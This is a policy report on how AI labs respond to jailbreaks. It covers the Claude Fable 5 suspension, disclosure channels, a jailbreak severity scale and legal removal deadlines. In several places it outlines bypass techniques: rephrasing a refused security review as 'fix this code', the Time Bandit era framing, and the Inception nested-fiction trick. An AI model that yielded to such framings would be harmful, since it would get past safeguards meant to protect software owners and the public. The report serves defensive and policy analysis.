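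Piet and colleagues also tried a method that does not depend on what a jailbreak looks like. When a model gives a harmful answer, software separates the suspected jailbreak from the question and tries it with ten other harmful questions. If the model answers several of them, the jailbreak is probably universal. The method caught 51 and 79 percent of the successful automated attacks, but it produced too many false positives to be fully automated. It would work better as an alarm for human analysts, who could then supply the examples for a patch.

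*DARWIN* (2026) describes a way to start patching before anyone has observed an attack. One AI system keeps generating new jailbreaks, and a guard trains continuously on the results. The guard caught an average of 95.0 percent of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. This could help a lab prepare for jailbreaks that an AI attacker is likely to find, but people may still think of others.

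Rapid response usually can't begin until the lab has a first example of the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a lab can recognise a harmful answer some time after the model gives it. Anthropic looks for examples by running more powerful classifiers on past conversations, paying up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hiring firms to watch forums and black markets. It expects an effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in five to ten, but that depends on finding jailbreaks quickly through these methods, which are less likely to reveal a private one. If a group uses a private jailbreak for three weeks before anyone notices, cutting the patching time from ten days to one reduces the response latency from 31 days to 22.

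### The cost of blocking too much

A lab can respond faster if it accepts more false positives, since a classifier that blocks a whole subject doesn't have to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. Anthropic took this approach when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

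Anthropic then spent several weeks improving the classifier. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still blocked dangerous requests. In August 2026, Anthropic said the update had reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. People could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

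This was a planned restriction at launch, but a lab could handle a newly discovered jailbreak the same way, with a broad block on the first day and a more precise classifier later. Legitimate users would then lose access for days or weeks instead of permanently. The lab would still have to finish the classifier after the danger had passed, when only legitimate users were complaining.

Labs can also exempt users who have a legitimate need. Anthropic manually vets such users before giving them a model whose answers the real-time classifiers do not restrict. With these exemptions, a cautious patch disrupts less legitimate work, but a new classifier does not stop someone who steals an exempt customer's key. Anthropic therefore monitors how exempt customers use the model and looks for leaked keys. When a key is stolen, its response time depends on how quickly it can detect the theft and cut off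 the account.

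## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show about fixing a reported jailbreak?

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline within five hours of a US government order on June 12, 2026, but the government lifted the order only 18 days later. During that time, Anthropic built a classifier that it says blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic and the government did not publicly agree on how serious the jailbreak was, so it is unclear whether the shutdown prevented any harm. The episode shows how quickly a lab acts on a report, but not how quickly it notices misuse, because the people known to have used the technique were researchers.

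### From release to restoration

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic expected people to find jailbreaks for Fable 5. According to SC Media, a public bug bounty of about 100,000 attempts had produced two jailbreaks that worked for specific tasks but no universal one. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

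Public claims about the model followed within days of its launch. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions reports from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and from another security researcher. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought up the findings during a call with the White House about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

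The table combines their account with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By June 11 | Amazon's researchers find the bypass |
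| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about it |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all customers |
| June 16 | Talks in Washington reach an impasse |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
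| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Accounts of the phone calls differ. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a Financial Times report that Jassy raised only broader concerns about frontier models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

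The directive required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government seems to have wanted this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the order meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

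### How long each step took

Anthropic switched the models off less than five hours after receiving the directive and about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. X took twelve days to partially block Grok's undressing images after India demanded action. The directive took effect immediately and threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic had little room to delay. The government could also act quickly because, as Kessler explained, this kind of letter to a single company does not need sign-off from other departments, unlike a licence application.

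The government lifted the controls 18 days later. Anthropic has not said when it began or finished the new classifier, only that it "moved quickly". If it began after the directive, the work took at most 18 days. It may have begun later, because the early talks seem to have been about the existing safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Anthropic's staff explained those safeguards to officials on June 15, hoping to get the restrictions removed. If work began only after the impasse of June 16, it took no more than two weeks.

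Under either limit, the fix could have taken the 1 to 10 days that Anthropic gives for an ordinary classifier fix, or much less. The rest of the 18 days may have gone into reviewing Amazon's evidence, having the government test the new safeguards and negotiating terms. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several commitments, including one to proactively detect and address security problems. The 18 days are therefore a poor measure of how long a patch takes.

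The order may have slowed the repair. It applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, who would not have been allowed to use or work on the models, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter of June 26 exempted these employees for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. The controls also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced outside testers of Fable's safeguards.

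### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. They used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

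Asking a model to fix code could help an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Someone could ask Fable to fix another company's code, compare the two versions and see where the original was vulnerable. Anthropic says that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may have been one of the test scripts Moussouris describes, since the obvious way to test a repair is to try the attack it is meant to stop.

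Moussouris sees these as ordinary defensive requests. Programmers need a model that can fix flaws and test the repairs, and she argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her, according to an excerpt posted by Willison (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", but that doesn't affect whether she described the report correctly. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris says they had not read the report, so their support adds little evidence about it.

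Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers nothing new.

The comparison with weaker models is weaker evidence about the jailbreak technique. If the researchers tested it on easy flaws, weaker models would find them too, whether or not the same prompt could make Fable reveal flaws that only Fable can find. Mowshowitz, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, reports this objection through the analogy of a bear that gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, where the problem is still that it got out.

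He proposes an experiment that could settle the matter. Testers would take real, unpatched software with an exploitable flaw that Mythos had found but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not exploit. People who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit it, some using Fable with the reported technique and others using the weaker models. If the people using Fable did no better, the bypass would be of little use to attackers. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

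Officials described a much more serious jailbreak than Moussouris does. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround that Amazon and five other companies found gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the National Security Agency examined the findings and concluded that users could remove the guardrails. The officials may have had evidence from the other companies that Moussouris never saw, or they may have treated one successful bypass as proof that the whole safeguard had failed.

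The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, later examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic's announcement, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, experts in the department that ordered the shutdown thought highly of the safeguards that were already in place. But the account comes from Anthropic rather than CAISI, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

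### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak and that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had imposed the export controls "reluctantly" after that refusal. IAPP reports that a White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate and used the controls only as "a last resort". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

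People close to Anthropic dispute this. They say the government had explicitly approved the release, executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and the 1 p.m. call gave a deadline but no details of the threat. They also deny that the company ever refused to fix anything. In its statement that evening, Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

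The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials asked, and its statement suggests it saw little to fix. A lab would normally handle a report it considers minor through its ordinary process, which takes days. The ninety-minute deadline was also hardly long enough for a patch, since Anthropic's 2025 test took at least that long, not counting deployment. In practice, Anthropic could meet the deadline only by switching the model off.

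The administration's case for caution rests partly on Anthropic's own warnings. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly. If users could easily get past Fable's safeguards, Fable might pose a similar danger. This is a good reason to take a report seriously before anyone has proved harm, but only if the bypass reaches the dangerous abilities, which is disputed.

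Distrust made the disagreement harder to resolve. Axios reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic's side says the company revoked that access without needing a threat. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of June 12 raised a broader concern than the jailbreak, that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Even a quick patch alone might not have satisfied the government.

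Nobody had agreed in advance on how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. While Fable was still offline, CNAS considered the severity of the reported jailbreak unresolved. It recommended a standing process in which government experts reproduce a reported attack, try variants, test it against other companies' models and only then choose a proportionate response. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common severity scale.

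### The new classifier

Anthropic's classifiers are cautious enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Some jailbreaks unlock only requests in this margin, such as routine debugging, while more serious ones also unlock harmful requests. Anthropic had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within the margin. The new classifier blocks that technique as well.

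The figure of over 99 percent applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a patched classifier will usually do worse against modified versions. Even the original technique may sometimes work if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63 percent. Anthropic says the few successful attempts may not produce information detailed enough to help an attacker. A long run of near-identical requests would also be fairly easy to notice in stored conversations.

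When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so the patch does little to stop an attacker from finding flaws as easy as those in the report. It adds real protection only if the jailbreak would also have worked on harder flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, and the published tests don't show whether it would.

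The harm to legitimate users is more certain. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it has not published how many. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had warned about this, since defenders do routine coding and debugging every day. She underestimated Anthropic's ability to block the technique, but she was right that blocking it would make Fable less useful to defenders. The number of extra flags matters because a small increase would be justified to close even a minor gap, while a large one could leave many programmers with a weaker model for their ordinary work.

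### The costs of switching off and of waiting

If the bypass was minor, the shutdown did a lot of damage for little benefit. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that had built it into their products had to find their connections to it and disable or reroute them, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available, so most customers lost only the advantage Fable had over the next best model.

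The loss of Mythos 5 was probably worse for security. Its users were vetted organisations looking for flaws in their own systems, and any flaw they would have found during the suspension stayed open to attackers. They also already had fewer safeguards to bypass. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back on June 26. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for partners elsewhere.

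If the bypass was serious, waiting could have been much more harmful. An attacker who used Fable to find an unknown flaw in widely used software could break into many systems before anyone fixed the flaw. Like the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign, the attacker could also keep access to those systems after losing the model.

While experts assess a reported jailbreak, switching the model off is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the jailbreak is serious, H is the expected harm per day if it is serious and the model stays on, and C is the loss per day from switching the model off. If p is 5 percent, H must be more than 20 times C. H should include only the harm that attackers could not have done with other models, which is why the comparison with weaker models matters. None of these values is known for Fable 5, and the two sides effectively disagreed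 about p and H.

The harm from a mistaken shutdown also depends on how long the assessment takes. If experts had reproduced the technique and determined its severity in two days, a needless shutdown would have done about a ninth as much harm as one lasting 18 days. A precautionary shutdown is much easier to justify if someone is ready to start the assessment immediately.

Less drastic measures were also possible. Anthropic could have sent more of Fable's coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days, much as it blocked most biology questions at launch. This would have annoyed programmers but left the model available for everything else. The government could have restricted Fable and left Mythos 5 with its vetted users. Mowshowitz argues that even if the technique was harmless, Anthropic should have taken Fable down first and argued afterwards, because a future request might concern a real emergency.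 That would establish a useful habit, but a widely used model could also go offline because of a mistaken report. Officials would therefore need to check such reports quickly and let the model return if they found nothing serious.

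## How does word of a jailbreak reach the labs that must fix it?

When an outsider finds a jailbreak, the lab can't start on a fix until the right team hears about it, which can take weeks. As of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had dedicated channels for reporting jailbreaks, mostly under non-disclosure agreements. None of the systems for reporting or sharing jailbreaks publishes how long individual fixes took.

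Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, could take its findings about Fable 5 straight to the company. Most people who find jailbreaks have no such contacts at a lab.

### From the finder to the right team

In November 2024, the researcher David Kuszmar discovered the "Time Bandit" jailbreak, in which ChatGPT would answer forbidden questions if he first got it to treat the conversation as taking place in an earlier century. According to heise online's news report *ChatGPT*, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting software flaws, and the FBI and other US authorities showed no interest. He tried again to reach OpenAI, this time with the news site BleepingComputer, but that also failed. He finally turned to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, SC Media reports, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988.

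In *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), CERT/CC says it notified OpenAI on December 16, between 16 and 45 days after Kuszmar discovered the jailbreak. OpenAI had mitigated it by January 30, when CERT/CC published the note, so the fix took at most another 45 days.

The earlier delay could arguably count as either detection time or remediation time. Kuszmar had contacted OpenAI soon after his discovery, but his message apparently had not reached anyone who could fix the problem. A lab that measures its response time from when the right team opens a report can truthfully announce a quick fix for a jailbreak that someone first reported a month earlier.

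A jailbreak that works on several companies' models needs a separate fix at each company. Kuszmar also reported one such jailbreak, Inception, in which the user asks a model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it where the model has no safeguards. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), almost identical wording worked on eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published its note on April 25. The note does not explain why X was notified 33 days after the first five companies.

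If each company had fixed the jailbreak ten days after hearing of it, ChatGPT would have blocked it from March 16 and Grok from April 18. Between those dates, anyone who could no longer use it on ChatGPT could have switched to Grok. The actual dates of the fixes are unknown, because CERT/CC reports that various companies changed their services but not which ones or when. The only company statement in its note came from DeepSeek, which described the finding, three weeks after notification, as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the model's architecture.

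### What each lab accepts

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the fullest account of the labs' own channels for jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both found jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several labs, so they describe the system as people who report jailbreaks. The table shows the state of these channels as they found it in August 2026. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

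| Company | Route for a jailbreak report | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for CBRN jailbreaks | Researchers must apply and sign an NDA that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for CBRN jailbreaks | Researchers must apply and sign an NDA, and need consent to discuss even resolved jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no NDA; researchers may tell other labs, and may publish after agreeing on the timing |
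| Google | Thumbs-down button or legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its programme for software flaws excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Its bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used the email address to report a universal jailbreak to xAI. He attached screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him, but he had no way of knowing whether anyone had read the message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage labs from responding, because a written record of a known risk could later help a victim prove negligence. A simpler explanation is that Grok's safety team was tiny at the time.

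Google's feedback buttons let a user flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Each is right about some jailbreaks, since Anthropic estimates that repairs take from days for an ordinary classifier fix to months for a deep flaw. But a slow repair is a poor reason not to accept reports, because a lab that knows about a deep flaw can at least ban the accounts exploiting it or restrict a feature in the meantime.

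Personal contacts help only partly. Gleave knows people at many labs and finds that they listen but dispute the severity of his findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Outsiders also take a legal risk, because probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use.

The reporting forms can add further delay. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model's exact version and whether the user reached it through a website, another company's product or an API. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details, so staff may have to write back before they can reproduce the problem. Only the forms from Google and CERT/CC have a field for whether the finder has published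 the flaw or is about to, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to fix first.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A lab that receives many reports also has to decide which are urgent. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

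A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get the level. CNAS had proposed four axes of its own a few days earlier, and three of them overlap with Anthropic's.

| CJS axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output significantly speeds up even expert hackers | Existing tools can do the same | Unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) |
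| Breadth | The technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single software flaw | Universality |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | Diffusion, in part |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Diffusion |

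CNAS's remaining axis, depth, has no direct equivalent in the CJS scale. It measures whether a jailbreak lasts for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth would matter a good deal in hacking. The 2025 espionage campaign, for example, needed hours of continuous work from Claude. CNAS's axes also apply to any kind of misuse, while the CJS scale covers only hacking. The larger difference is that CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive and assess reports, whereas Anthropic designed its scale for labs to use when communicating with governments.

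Graders may raise a jailbreak's level above the one set by its CJS total, for example if no fix is possible in the near term or if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, however, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

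Anthropic's most instructive example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find this flaw:

1. If this happens in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The capability gain is large, so the grader goes on to the other three axes, and the jailbreak receives a higher level.
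2. If it happens today, every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if the prompt is public and works on the first try.

The model gives the attacker the same information in both cases, but only in 2021 is that information hard to get elsewhere. A score can therefore become outdated, including by becoming too low. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, but gets the full score if someone posts it online the next day. A lab that had put the report in a slow queue would then need to notice the post and grade the jailbreak again.

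### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic plans to base its response on the score. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It has committed to quickly investigating significant jailbreaks, notifying the government and sharing the new safeguards for independent testing.

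Constant monitoring could remove the kind of delay that Kuszmar and Barton-Cooper met. Anthropic promised immediate mitigation but set no limit on how long confirmation may take, which weakens the promise. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, and much of the harm may have happened by then. The announcement gives no response times for less severe jailbreaks.

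Experience in software security suggests caution about relying on such scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS scale to CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. US federal agencies used CVSS for years to set repair deadlines, but the government has replaced it for this purpose, partly because the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. None of the CJS scale's four axes measures actual use either, although graders could raise the level for that reason. The scale also doesn't account for where the model is running, even though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

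### How labs share reports

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025, all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* confirms that members have shared collections of jailbreaks. In April, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the arrangement to exchange information about Chinese competitors that copy their models' abilities.

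The Forum does not publish how many jailbreaks members have shared or how quickly, whereas GIFCT at least counts the hashes in its database. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found the details of how members use the agreement unclear and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with other companies. The agreement covers only Forum members, so if they had used it to share Inception, the warning would not have reached X, Mistral or DeepSeek. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership.

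The Frontier Model Forum keeps the exchange confidential partly to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum also argued that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are separate tools, and that combining them could make each work worse (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). This is reasonable, because engineers may share more openly if their messages will not become public. But someone else then has to inform the public about response times.

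Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several universities and companies released on July 1, 2026, lets the finder notify many organisations at once. The finder fills in one form with six required fields and selects the recipients, and the software produces a machine-readable report. At launch it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff review them and coordinate with the affected companies if they think action is warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool speeds up fixes.

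Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the company has fixed it. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair is unusually hard. Time Bandit became public 45 days after CERT/CC notified OpenAI, and Inception after 50. That deadline may be too long for most jailbreaks. Software companies often have to wait for customers to install a patch, but a lab can update a model for everyone on its own servers, and Anthropic says it can often do so within ten days.

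The US government's new AI clearinghouse is meant to find and repair software vulnerabilities. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), directed the Treasury to set it up, and the White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. Anthropic has promised to take part, but neither the order's instructions for the clearinghouse nor the launch announcement mentions jailbreaks. Gold Eagle could help repair software flaws that someone found with a jailbroken model, but it would not necessarily help a lab fix the model.

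| System | What it passes on | What it publishes about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities, among members | No times |
| FLARE-AI | Any AI flaw, to recipients the finder selects | No times; it does not store reports centrally |
| CERT/CC | Flaws it agrees to coordinate, to affected companies | Dates of notification and publication, but not of each fix |
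| Gold Eagle | Software flaws, to government and industry | No times for jailbreaks |

### Secrecy before and after a fix

Critics of the NDAs accept that a powerful jailbreak should stay secret until the lab has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that criminals could copy a published technique and collect dangerous information before the lab patches the model. They object to keeping the jailbreak secret indefinitely after the fix, because outsiders then can't tell whether the fix took a day or six months. The NDAs also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second lab whose model has the same weakness.

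The labs have some good reasons for strict terms. Detailed instructions for a chemical weapon remain dangerous after the model stops providing them. Peng and colleagues found that a patch may leave variants of a jailbreak working, so a description of a fixed jailbreak could still help an attacker. Some programmes also test unreleased products. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for example, invited researchers to attack classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed publicly.

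Strict terms can also make leaks more likely. CERT/CC has found that people who discover software flaws often publish them to force a repair if they see no responsible way to disclose them. Some skilled testers may also stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". They propose a compromise in which full prompts and harmful answers stay secret, but researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and can warn governments and other affected labs at any time. This would address the danger of leaked weapons instructions, but only partly the danger of variants. Anthropic already accepts something similar for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* also sets timelines for disclosing flaws it finds in other companies' software, so Anthropic evidently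 thinks that deadlines can be safe in some cases.

Opening reporting channels to everyone would create more work for labs. In one study, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Labs could receive many near-identical reports, as software developers already do now that AI tools find flaws so easily. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Vetting researchers in advance keeps the volume down but excludes outsiders who find something serious by chance.

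Labs also grade the reports they receive, often by criteria they don't publish, and a lab that advertises its model's resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to score a successful one low. The CJS scale makes the criteria public but doesn't remove this conflict of interest. A lab can't lower the final level, but it can judge the capability gain to be zero, which was close to Anthropic's position on the Amazon jailbreak. Resilient Cyber therefore proposes that an independent standards body own the scale and suggests OWASP, a software security nonprofit where Resilient Cyber's author helped found a competing project. Independent graders would need experts who can judge dangerous answers and enough access to the model to reproduce them. People who find jailbreaks have an incentive to seek high scores, which can bring them a larger reward or more attention.

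Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, notify every affected lab at once and publish how long each model took to fix. Publishing these times after the fixes would reveal no techniques, so there is little reason to keep them secret. The figures would need to include the dates when each report arrived, when the lab confirmed the jailbreak and when the fix reached all users. If the time were measured only from confirmation, reports that got only an automated reply would be left out.

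## What deadlines does the law set, and are they met?

Laws in the EU, India and the United States give platforms between one and 48 hours to remove certain content. AI developers have between one and 15 days to report a serious incident, but no major AI law sets a fixed deadline for fixing a misused model. In the EU's official test, most large platforms assessed the majority of hate-speech reports within a day. However, a Slovak group found that Facebook took a median of 41 days.

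### Removing, reporting and fixing

A company whose image generator undresses women in photos may have to remove the resulting pictures from its platform, tell an authority what happened, and change the generator so it stops making them. It can meet one of these duties while neglecting the others. During the Grok wave, X could have deleted every reported picture within two days while Grok went on making thousands of new ones an hour.

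The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

| Law | Duty | Deadline | What starts the clock | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content | Remove | 1 hour | An authority's removal order arrives | June 2022 |
| India's IT Rules | Remove | 3 hours | A court or government order arrives | February 2026 |
| India's IT Rules | Remove | 2 hours | A complaint arrives about sexual images or impersonation, including AI fakes | February 2026 |
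| US Take It Down Act | Remove | 48 hours | A valid request arrives from the person shown | May 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Decide on a notice | None ("timely") | A user's notice arrives | February 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | January 2027 |
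| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Report | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The developer becomes aware of the incident | August 2025 |
| China's rules on generative AI | Remove, correct the model and report | None ("promptly") | The provider finds illegal content | August 2023 |

### How the removal rules work

The EU's one-hour rule is the strictest, but authorities seldom use it. The European Commission counted at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023 and said most led to quick removal. By comparison, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in a single day under its own rules. An authority must normally explain the procedure to a company 12 hours before sending it a first order. Governments can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for systematically missing the deadline.

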